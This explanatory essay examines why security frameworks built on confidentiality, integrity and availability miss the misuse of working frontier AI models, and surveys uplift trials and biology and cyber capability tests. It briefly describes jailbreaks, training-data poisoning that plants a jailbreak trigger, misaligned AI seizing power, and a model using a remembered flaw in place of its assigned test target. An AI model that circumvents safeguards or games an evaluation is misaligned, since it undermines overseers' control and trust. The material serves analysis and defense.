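# When the AI Model Is the Hazard: Asset Protection, Access Control and the Protect Function for Dangerous Capabilities

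## What cybersecurity frameworks protect, and from whom

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and the information on them against theft, damage and disruption. A cybersecurity framework is a structured list of outcomes an organization should achieve to get that protection, general enough for both a hospital and a bank to use. One of the most widely used is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), now in version 2.0, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes technical standards. Organizations can adopt the CSF voluntarily or governments can mandate it, and either way each organization decides how to achieve the outcomes (NIST, 2024).

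Companies that build advanced AI have servers, staff, customer records and trade secrets, and cybersecurity frameworks suit these well enough, as they do in other organizations. But these companies' most capable models can also contribute to serious harm while working as designed, without anyone having broken in. The standard vocabulary of security is hard to apply to that case.

### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities, controls and risk

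The patient records that a small medical clinic keeps on its server are an asset. NIST's online glossary lists nine definitions of *asset*, and one of the broadest covers anything that has value to a person or an organization. Hardware and software count, as do intangible things such as a patent, a capability or a reputation. One definition adds that stakeholders determine an asset's value by considering what its loss would mean to them.

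NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* is the standard reference on threats, vulnerabilities and risk. NIST wrote it for federal bodies, but companies may use it too. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, whether by unauthorized access, disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or by denial of service. Sources of threats include a thief who wants the clinic's records, a receptionist who deletes a folder by mistake, a failing disk and a flood. Security people use the term "threat actor" only for a person or group whose deliberate acts could cause harm. Assessors following NIST's guide examine such adversaries' intent, capability and choice of target.

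A vulnerability is a weakness that a source of threats could exploit. For example, the clinic's server might lack an update, or nobody might know who has a key to the back room. NIST looks for vulnerabilities in procedures, management and outside suppliers as well as in machines. Its *security control* entry describes controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Door locks, passwords and nightly backups are all controls.

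Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. NIST's guide divides likelihood into the chance that the event starts and the chance that it then does harm. Thieves may seldom target a small clinic, but if its server is years out of date, those who do will probably succeed. The guide then narrows the subject to information security risks, which it defines as those that arise from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

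### The three properties

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes its definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability from US statute. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on who may see information, and its loss is unauthorized disclosure, as when a thief copies a clinic's records. Integrity means guarding against improper changes, and its loss is unauthorized modification or destruction, as when somebody alters the blood type in a patient's file. Availability means timely and reliable access, which the clinic loses when malicious software locks the staff out.

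How much each property matters depends on the information. NIST has agencies rate the potential impact of losing each one as low, moderate or high. In its examples, confidentiality does not apply to information on a public website. Sensitive police investigation files rate high on confidentiality and moderate on integrity and availability. Sensor readings in the control system of a power plant that supplies a military installation rate high on integrity and availability, but confidentiality does not apply to them. A false reading might do a lot of damage, while a stranger seeing the voltage presumably does none.

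The top rating covers harms as grave as loss of life, but an agency rates only the harm that follows when one of the three properties fails.

### The six functions of the CSF

The CSF groups its outcomes under six functions, which divide into 22 categories and then into subcategories. The clinic can illustrate each function.

| Function | What it covers | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy and responsibility for cybersecurity | The owners decide how much risk they will tolerate and make one partner answerable for security |
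| Identify | Understanding of assets, suppliers and risks | The office manager lists every computer, program and supplier |
| Protect | Measures that secure the assets | Each employee logs in personally and sees only the records the job requires |
| Detect | Discovery and analysis of possible attacks | Software raises an alert when one account copies thousands of files at night |
| Respond | Action once an incident has come to light | The manager shuts the account and notifies the patients |
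| Recover | Restoration of assets and operations | A technician checks that the backup is sound and restores the records from it |

NIST draws the functions as a wheel with Govern at the hub, so the rows are not steps to follow in order. It says organizations should carry out Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect continuously, and keep Respond and Recover ready at all times.

An organization writes a profile to fit the CSF to its own circumstances. A current profile records the outcomes it achieves today, and a target profile records the ones it wants. The organization then plans work to close the gap between them. Groups with shared concerns can use a common profile, and NIST released a preliminary draft of one for AI in December 2025.

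NIST modeled the structure of its separate framework for AI risks on the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) proposed a core of functions, with profiles and tiers, and described this structure as similar to the CSF's. Use would be voluntary, and users would choose their own methods. The resulting *AI Risk Management Framework* has its own functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and profiles that adapt them to a particular setting.

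The two frameworks are alike mostly in form. The concept paper defines risk as the probability of an event together with its consequences, without mentioning confidentiality, integrity or availability. The people at risk include individuals, groups and society at large. NIST does not present the CSF as covering all this. It writes there that AI has cybersecurity and privacy risks along with many other types, and refers readers to the AI framework. A company that has both documents may therefore still have to work out what either one means for a customer who has logged in properly and wants something harmful.

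### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas older systems each had one function.

Developers train such a model rather than writing its rules by hand. They feed enormous quantities of text and other data to a network of connected nodes, and whenever the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strength of its connections. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine what the model does. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions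 of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The trained model is stored as a set of files.

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's service, either on a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can inspect requests and answers, block a reply or close an account.

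Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and retrain it at will, without going through a company. Some developers publish their weights, and a model that anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model.

A model is also distinct from the system around it. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. These parts may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies. Someone who has only the weights does not have the filter and has no reason to build one.

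Filters are one kind of safeguard, the term AI developers use for measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards have become more prominent as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added extra safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

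NIST uses "safeguards" as a synonym for security controls, which protect a system and its information. AI developers use the word for measures that protect other people from what the system might produce. It is clearest to call the lock on the clinic's door a control and the chatbot's refusal a safeguard.

### A harm without a breach

Suppose somebody opens an account with an AI company, pays for it, and logs in with the right password. The user gives the model the code of another firm's program, which many businesses use, and asks it to find flaws. Nobody has tampered with the model or tried to jailbreak it, and the request looks like those programmers send every day to check their own work. The model finds a serious flaw and explains it. The user then exploits the flaw to break into one of those businesses and steal its customers' records.

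Current systems can easily do the model's part in this. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes spending six hours with two free AI models and finding a real flaw in an add-on for WordPress, the website software, that more than 40,000 sites used. He reported the flaw. Professionals work on a much larger scale. Project Glasswing, an effort by the AI company Anthropic, had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In December, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the company's tests had found unknown flaws in macOS, Linux and the compiler for the Rust programming language.

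*Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) covered Google's announcement in May of the first known case in which a threat actor used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. By November, Google was seeing state-backed and criminal groups adopt AI across their operations, including frameworks in which several AI agents work together on an intrusion (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Real attackers may well use stolen accounts or open-weight models, but the example assumes a valid account and an untampered model because these assumptions remove everything a security team would normally look for.

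The confidentiality of the AI company's own system is intact when the answer goes out. The weights have not left the company's machines, and no other customer's data has leaked. The system sent only a reply to the person who asked for it, which is what the service is for. Revealing the flaw did not breach confidentiality either, because confidentiality, as NIST defines it, concerns restrictions that somebody with authority has put on information, and nobody had restricted a fact that nobody knew.

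Integrity is also intact, because no one altered or destroyed the weights, the filters or the logs, and the answer was correct. Availability is the easiest of the three to confirm, since the service stayed up and every customer, including this one, got prompt replies.

A better objection is that this was unauthorized use, since the company's terms of service surely forbid break-ins, and the statutory definition of information security includes protection from unauthorized use. But under that definition, the purpose of the protection is to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the company still has all three. The request also might not have revealed the user's intent, because a reporter who wants a flaw fixed and a thief who wants to exploit it could type the same words.

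The user's theft of records harmed the business and its customers, and the firm that wrote the program must quickly release a fix. For the business, this is an ordinary security incident, and the standard cybersecurity terms all apply. It had an asset, a threat actor exploited a vulnerability, and confidentiality failed. On the same day, the AI company recorded a customer logging in, asking a question and getting an answer.

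NIST's guide offers the AI company one way to include this harm in its own risk assessment. NIST tells organizations to consider harm to other organizations and to the nation, and it mentions threats that pass through one organization to reach another. A generous reading would include the business's loss in the AI company's assessment. This is most plausible in a cyber case, where an information system loses its confidentiality. If the user asks for help with a pathogen instead, people may fall ill without any loss to an information system.

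The CSF's treatment of privacy is a partial precedent for this kind of harm. NIST notes there that an organization's ordinary data processing can harm people without any cybersecurity incident, and it has a separate privacy framework to use alongside the CSF. A frontier model poses a similar difficulty with higher stakes. What should "asset", "threat actor", "access control" and "protect" mean for a company whose own model, while working correctly, helps a paying customer injure someone else?

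## What changes when the protected asset is itself dangerous

When an asset is dangerous, keeping it safe and keeping people safe from it are different jobs, though one lock can sometimes do both. A museum locks up a painting to prevent theft and damage. A zoo locks up a tiger partly for the same reason, but mainly to stop it from attacking visitors. Even if no tiger is ever stolen, the zoo can still fail to protect visitors, for example by letting ticket holders into the enclosure.

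A painting and a tiger are both assets because their owners value them, but the tiger is also a hazard, which means it can cause harm by its nature or normal operation, even if no one has tampered with it. A frontier model that is good at finding software flaws is both an asset and a hazard. Its developer wants to keep it secret, unaltered and running, but a model in that condition can still help someone break into computer systems.

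The two descriptions can even require opposite actions. A company that switches off a dangerous model protects other people from it but causes an outage for its customers, which is a loss of availability.

### Theft, compromise, malfunction and misuse

Discussions of AI security often merge four different events. In a theft, somebody copies the model's weights, and the original keeps working as before. In a compromise, somebody changes the system so that it serves them. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), NIST's catalog of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who plant material in a model's training data so that a particular phrase later acts as a jailbreak. A malfunction can happen without an attacker. The model might tell a nurse the wrong dose, for instance. The catalog excludes such errors because they are not attacks. In a misuse, the model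 works and its user does harm with the result.

| Event | What has gone wrong in the developer's system | Typical cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Confidentiality has failed | An intruder or a disloyal employee | Guarding the weights |
| Compromise | Integrity has failed | An attacker who can alter the model or its data | Checking data and changes |
| Malfunction | The output is wrong, or the service fails | A flaw in design or training | Testing and better engineering |
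| Misuse | Possibly nothing | A user with a harmful purpose | Limits on what the model will do, and for whom |

One event can lead to another, as when a thief misuses a stolen model. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse. Securing the weights more tightly will not correct a wrong dose. Improving accuracy reduces such errors, but it also makes a model that finds real flaws more useful to someone who wants to exploit them.

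### The argument against relying on the three properties

The case that ordinary security frameworks miss misuse has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Security frameworks treat risk as the loss of an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. Someone can misuse a working model and cause harm while all three properties remain intact.
3. A company that applies a framework only in those terms can therefore satisfy it fully and leave its main risk untouched.

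Readers of NIST's lists of impacts may object to the first premise, because those lists include harms well beyond damage to a company's servers. In its 2004 categorization standard, NIST has agencies consider harm to individuals as well as to their own operations and assets. The later *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* adds harm to other organizations and the nation, and its examples include injury and loss of life, damage to a critical infrastructure sector and harm to national security.

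However, as in the 2004 standard, the guide counts harm only when it follows from a failure of one of the three properties. A patient's death counts if it happened because malware locked the clinic's records, but not if a pathogen that somebody made with a chatbot's accurate advice caused it.

The guide's introduction describes information security risk more loosely, as the risk associated with the "operation and use" of information systems. An AI company could cite that phrase to include misuse in its list of risks. But the formal definition a few pages later returns to the three properties, so including misuse would be the company's choice.

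The scope of "harm to others" is also unclear. When NIST describes the guidance elsewhere, it lists people in the organization, people the organization serves, its partners, and the nation at large. A stranger who has never dealt with the AI company fits that list only as a member of the nation, so a stranger who lives abroad may not fit it at all.

The objection therefore refutes the premise only when it is carelessly stated as the claim that security frameworks consider only the owner's losses. NIST does consider a wide range of consequences, but the argument depends only on the narrow range of causes it considers.

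### Whether misuse is a security failure after all

One objection to the second premise is that a jailbreak must breach something. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim. Three of their categories are closely related to the traditional security properties: availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. They also include "misuse enablement," in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm others. The extra category is reasonable evidence that misuse does not fit well under the other three.

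Yet their definition of an integrity violation is broad enough to support the objection. It covers interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. If a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about pathogens, refusal is one of those objectives, and a jailbreak defeats it. A jailbreak is harder to count as an integrity violation under the older statutory definition, because it leaves the weights unchanged. On balance the objection succeeds for jailbreaks, since a security team can treat one as an attack on a safeguard with little change to its usual terms.

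Even the term "misuse enablement" does not describe what happens when a user never needs a jailbreak. For example, the customer who asked a model for the flaws in another firm's program did not get around any technical restriction.

The company could still call the episode unauthorized use under its terms, and may well be right as a matter of contract. But suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and only one bans using them for break-ins in its terms. The same user could get the same answer from either model and rob the same business. It would be odd to say that only the company with the stricter terms had suffered a security failure, when the harm to the business is identical.

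The label also comes late. A ban in the terms gives the company grounds to close the account once somebody learns what the user did, and may deter some people, but on its own it does not identify the harmful request when it is made.

Both premises hold in a narrower form, but the conclusion is too strong. Ordinary security does not leave misuse "untouched," because it keeps the weights on machines where the developer can filter requests and produces the account records that investigators need. Misuse is also not necessarily a company's "main" risk. If a model adds little to what a search engine offers, the theft of trade secrets may matter more.

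The condition "only in those terms" also matters, because an organization can add an outcome about misuse to its CSF target profile. Without one, a company can achieve every outcome it has defined by confidentiality, integrity and availability and still have no measure aimed at a person who wants harmful help from a working model, and an auditor who checked only those outcomes would report no problems.

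### Explosives, chemicals and classified documents

Protecting a dangerous asset is different from protecting people from it. A lock on an explosives store does both, since it serves the owner and the neighbors. But a store can also blow up without a thief, which is a good reason to build it far from any houses. The distance serves only to protect people from the explosives.

The lock also does not stop a resentful quarry worker who has a key, and a model's authorized user is in much the same position. The model is harder to manage because it can give the same answer any number of times without depleting anything, whereas a manager who counts the store's limited stock can find out that some is missing.

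At a chemical plant, a stuck valve or an attacker who alters the control software could cause the same release of gas. The safety engineers would call the stuck valve a failure, and the security team would call the attack a loss of integrity. Some measures, such as a wall around the tank, help in both cases, but in both cases something in the plant has gone wrong. Misuse of a model is more like a customer buying a legitimate product and making a poison from it while the plant runs perfectly.

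Classified documents are the hardest example for the distinction because keeping them secret protects other people. A list of a government's informants is dangerous only if the wrong person reads it, so guarding the asset and containing the hazard are the same job. NIST's categorization standard, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), does not apply to classified information, according to a bulletin on the standard. But the idea of confidentiality fits such information very well.

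Model weights can be dangerous even if nobody steals them, because an AI company, unlike a government with classified files, makes its money by answering strangers' questions. If theft were the only danger, as with the list of informants, good ordinary security would be enough. Some of the model's answers may also contain new information, which no official has had the chance to classify.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

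EternalBlue was a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Fortune (2017) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built it for its own use, and that a group called the Shadow Brokers then obtained it and published it online.

The NSA had reportedly used the tool for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, and it warned Microsoft about the theft. Much earlier, some worried officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should reveal it to Microsoft, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017).

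On May 12, 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment, using exploits stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix on March 14, but many computers still lacked it. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), which was not a specific target. Thirty-four had infected devices that staff could not use. The other 46 were not classed as infected but reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The auditors report an estimated 19,494 canceled appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. An NHS technology body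 believed that nobody had stolen patient data, so the harm to patients came almost entirely from lost availability.

For the NSA, this was the theft of an asset, and the standard vocabulary describes it well because the agency had a valuable secret and failed to keep it. But the patients had no stake in the agency's tool, and listing it as a lost asset would give little idea of what the loss did to them. The exploit worked for the criminals as it had for the agency, giving them access to Windows computers.

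In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison fits the theft, but unlike a missile in a guarded depot, the NSA's secret had weakened other people's defenses for years before it was stolen, because Microsoft could not fix a flaw it did not know about. Many US national security and critical infrastructure systems contained the same vulnerable software, as Schneier points out in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*.

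So the NSA could not fully protect both its tool and the public. Keeping the flaw secret preserved the tool but left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. Telling Microsoft would have led to a fix that largely spoiled the tool. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017) reports that the government released an updated charter for the process in November 2017. The charter sets out how officials decide whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep it for operations and intelligence. This is a rare case of an owner having a formal process for deciding whether an asset is too dangerous to other people to keep.

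The NSA lost the confidentiality of EternalBlue before criminals could use it, so the case does not prove that a model can do harm with all three properties intact. Containing a hazard reduces its harm, but so does protecting its likely targets, and EternalBlue also shows how much those targets can do for themselves. Every NHS organization that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and the NHS technology body told the National Audit Office that relatively simple action would have protected them.

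### Hazards and threats

Safety engineers and security engineers both try to prevent harm, but safety engineers usually start with the hazard and security engineers with the threat. Safety engineers identify what could hurt people, such as toxic gas in a tank, and work out which failures, mistakes or conditions could release it. They mostly assume that nobody is trying to cause the accident. Security engineers work out who might attack, what the attacker wants and how they would get it.

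Both habits appear in NIST's risk guide. Assessors judge how likely an attack is by studying the adversary, but for a flood or a failing disk they use historical evidence and other data. The methods differ because adversaries respond to defenses. An attacker who meets a strong control may wait, choose a weaker target, bring more resources or change methods, which NIST calls "threat shifting." Corroded pipes don't adapt, so last year's failure rate predicts pipe failures better than last year's attack count predicts attacks.

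Analyzing the misuse of a working model requires both safety and security engineering. The model is a hazard in the safety engineer's sense because it can contribute to harm without any tampering, so an analyst who looked only for intrusions might miss the misuse. But the person misusing it behaves like the security engineer's adversary, and may reword a refused request or try another company's model. An analyst who treated harmful requests as random accidents would therefore probably underestimate how often they succeed.

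The "predisposing condition" may be the closest thing to a hazard in NIST's guide. It is a standing feature of an organization or its surroundings that makes a threat event more or less likely to end in harm, such as a building's location in a flood-prone region. An AI company could record a dangerous capability as a predisposing condition. But such a condition matters only once a threat event has begun, and a customer's permitted question is not a threat event under the guide's definition, so the company would still need a separate entry for permitted questions.

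### A model that acts on its own initiative

In all these cases of misuse, a person intends the harm. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might also do damage that nobody asked for. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

Some researchers argue that if a future AI surpassed humans in virtually all cognitive abilities, a misaligned version might take power for its own ends, while an aligned one would serve whoever controlled it, including people with malicious aims. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Today's systems might involve the same tradeoff, with less at stake. If so, a developer cannot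 rely on making its model more obedient as a way to prevent misuse.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed that companies treat models as insider risks, the term for dangers from people who already have legitimate access. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay of October 10, Nadella (2026) explains that a model need not be malicious to pose this risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. He wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, an idea he traces to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He writes that companies should assume the model is compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Neely (2026), in *Treat your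 AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the proposal in Sydney in November and argued that every model and agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does.

This proposal moves the model from the list of assets to the list of threat sources, and the standard vocabulary still fits fairly well. An agent that deletes a customer database damages availability, and one that sends out private email damages confidentiality. It is less clear which kind of threat source the agent is. NIST's guide has one category for failures of equipment and software that the organization controls, and another for adversaries, whose intent assessors must judge. A model that pursued its own goals would arguably fit both.

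Nadella addresses companies that give models access to their own data and operations, and his proposals suit that use. They could also protect outsiders, since an agent without a network connection cannot attack another firm's network. They help much less when the harm comes from an answer to a customer. The customer has permission to ask, the model stays within its permissions when it replies, and someone reading the tamper-proof record of the exchange might see no reason to use the emergency brake.

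## Dangerous capabilities and how uplift is measured

A model's correct answer might replace months of training for a customer, or it might add nothing because the same answer is on the first page of a web search. To measure how much a model adds to a danger, researchers have to compare what people can do with the model to what they could do without it.

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, such as solving problems in virus experiments or finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Uplift is how much the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. It depends on what the person already knows, so a model that knows as much as a good graduate student may give a beginner a lot of uplift but an experienced virologist little.

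### The arithmetic of uplift

Researchers report uplift as either a difference, p₁ − p₀, or a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀, where p₀ is the chance of success with the best alternative and p₁ is the chance with the model. If a model raises the chance from 1% to 3%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 3. A rise from 40% to 42% is also two points, but the ratio is only 1.05. Ratios look largest when successes are rare, but they are also least reliable then, because one more success in a small comparison group can change them a lot.

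The success rate is only one part of the danger:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. A new model triples that chance, and twice as many people try because the attack now looks easier.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 | 1% | 1 |
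| With the model, same number of attempts | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| With the model, twice as many attempts | 200 | 3% | 6 |

If every success does the same harm, the model has multiplied the expected harm by six. A study that measured only success rates would correctly report threefold uplift, but a forecast of harm based on that number would be half as large as it should be. Even a perfect trial would not measure the extra attempts, because the researchers decide how many people try. It would also not measure a change in severity, such as when the model leads attackers to choose a more harmful weapon.

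Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what available models and other sources already make possible. In the example, it is five extra successes a year multiplied by the harm each one does. If a rival company already sells a model with the same effect, people are already making 200 attempts a year, each with a 3% chance of success. Another model of equal ability then adds no marginal risk, even though its uplift over a search engine is still threefold.

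A developer can make this argument honestly and still contribute to a problem, because small increases compound. If ten releases each raise the chance of success by a tenth, together they multiply it by about 2.6, even though no single release looks important.

### Knowledge tests

The cheapest way to look for a dangerous capability is to give the model an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has questions on fixing practical problems in virus experiments. OpenAI uses 322 of them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report it published with that model. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a model must pick every true statement and no false ones.

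Thirty-six virology experts averaged about 22% on a set of questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties.

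Newer models score higher still. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reports a score of about 61% for the model OpenAI released on November 17 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored roughly three points lower. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, the new model improved modestly in one and scored lower in two, so SecureBio saw no large jump in biology capability.

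These scores do not show that a beginner with the model could do the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another new model, treats the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. It adds that the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material.

Refusals also make scores hard to interpret, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its calculation, while OpenAI reports a second score that counts each refusal as correct, to get a cautious upper bound. GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's four tests of help for novices show how much the handling of refusals can affect scores.

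| Test | People compared | OpenAI's threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pick up in practice | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
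| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The model scores above or below the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depending only on how OpenAI treats refusals. OpenAI also thinks two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning they can no longer measure much further progress, and is considering retiring them.

### Trials with people

An exam taken by a model cannot measure uplift directly, because uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help. Several studies in 2023 and 2024 compared people with and without a chatbot and found little uplift, but these results are now outdated. The studies used models far weaker than today's and mostly tested written planning and searches for information.

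Anthropic ran a planning trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trials for the six other companies it checked, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

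Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections. They criticize earlier trials for having very few participants. With ten people in a group, one or two unusually good planners can change the result. A grader can judge whether a plan looks sound, but not whether its author could carry it out.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked under one of the two conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the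 four tests that had an expert comparison. Despite the models' safeguards, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

This is strong evidence of uplift on paper. To test whether it carries over to a laboratory, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized controlled trial in the summer of 2025. In such a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be similar. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind.

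The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The five tasks together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The instructions stated goals but gave no procedures.

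The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but so few participants succeeded that the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that models lowered the success rate or that they doubled it.

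Other results lean toward some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and more people in the group with models reached each step in all but one case. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

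Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What a laboratory result means for an outbreak

The result surprised most of the experts who tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with access to models would complete the core tasks. The median virology expert predicted 40%, eight times the actual figure.

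Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters' median was 0.3% before they learned the trial's result and 0.2% afterward. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

The forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. The smaller increase makes sense because the "chance of success" in the formula covers everything an attacker must do, not only the laboratory tasks. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak also included accidental releases, and help for novice attackers would not make an accident at an established laboratory more likely, so the forecast for deliberate attacks alone might have risen more steeply.

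### Cyber tests

Cyber capability is easier to test than biological capability because the model can often do the whole task itself. Researchers put a program in an isolated environment, ask the model to break into it, and check automatically whether the attack worked.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack, and asked it to find unknown flaws and exploit them. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. The model broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours. When the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, they had the model adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

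Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own testers did see successful attacks on hardened targets, so either the two sets of results disagree somewhat or the testers defined "hardened" differently.

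A model's memory of published flaws can inflate these scores. On one public test built from 41 known flaws in a browser component, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. In at least one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore made a version of the test with only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

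Some testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, also use cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. A range can show whether a model can link many steps of an attack together. Unless the range has defenders who watch and respond, success there may overstate how well the model would do on a well-guarded network.

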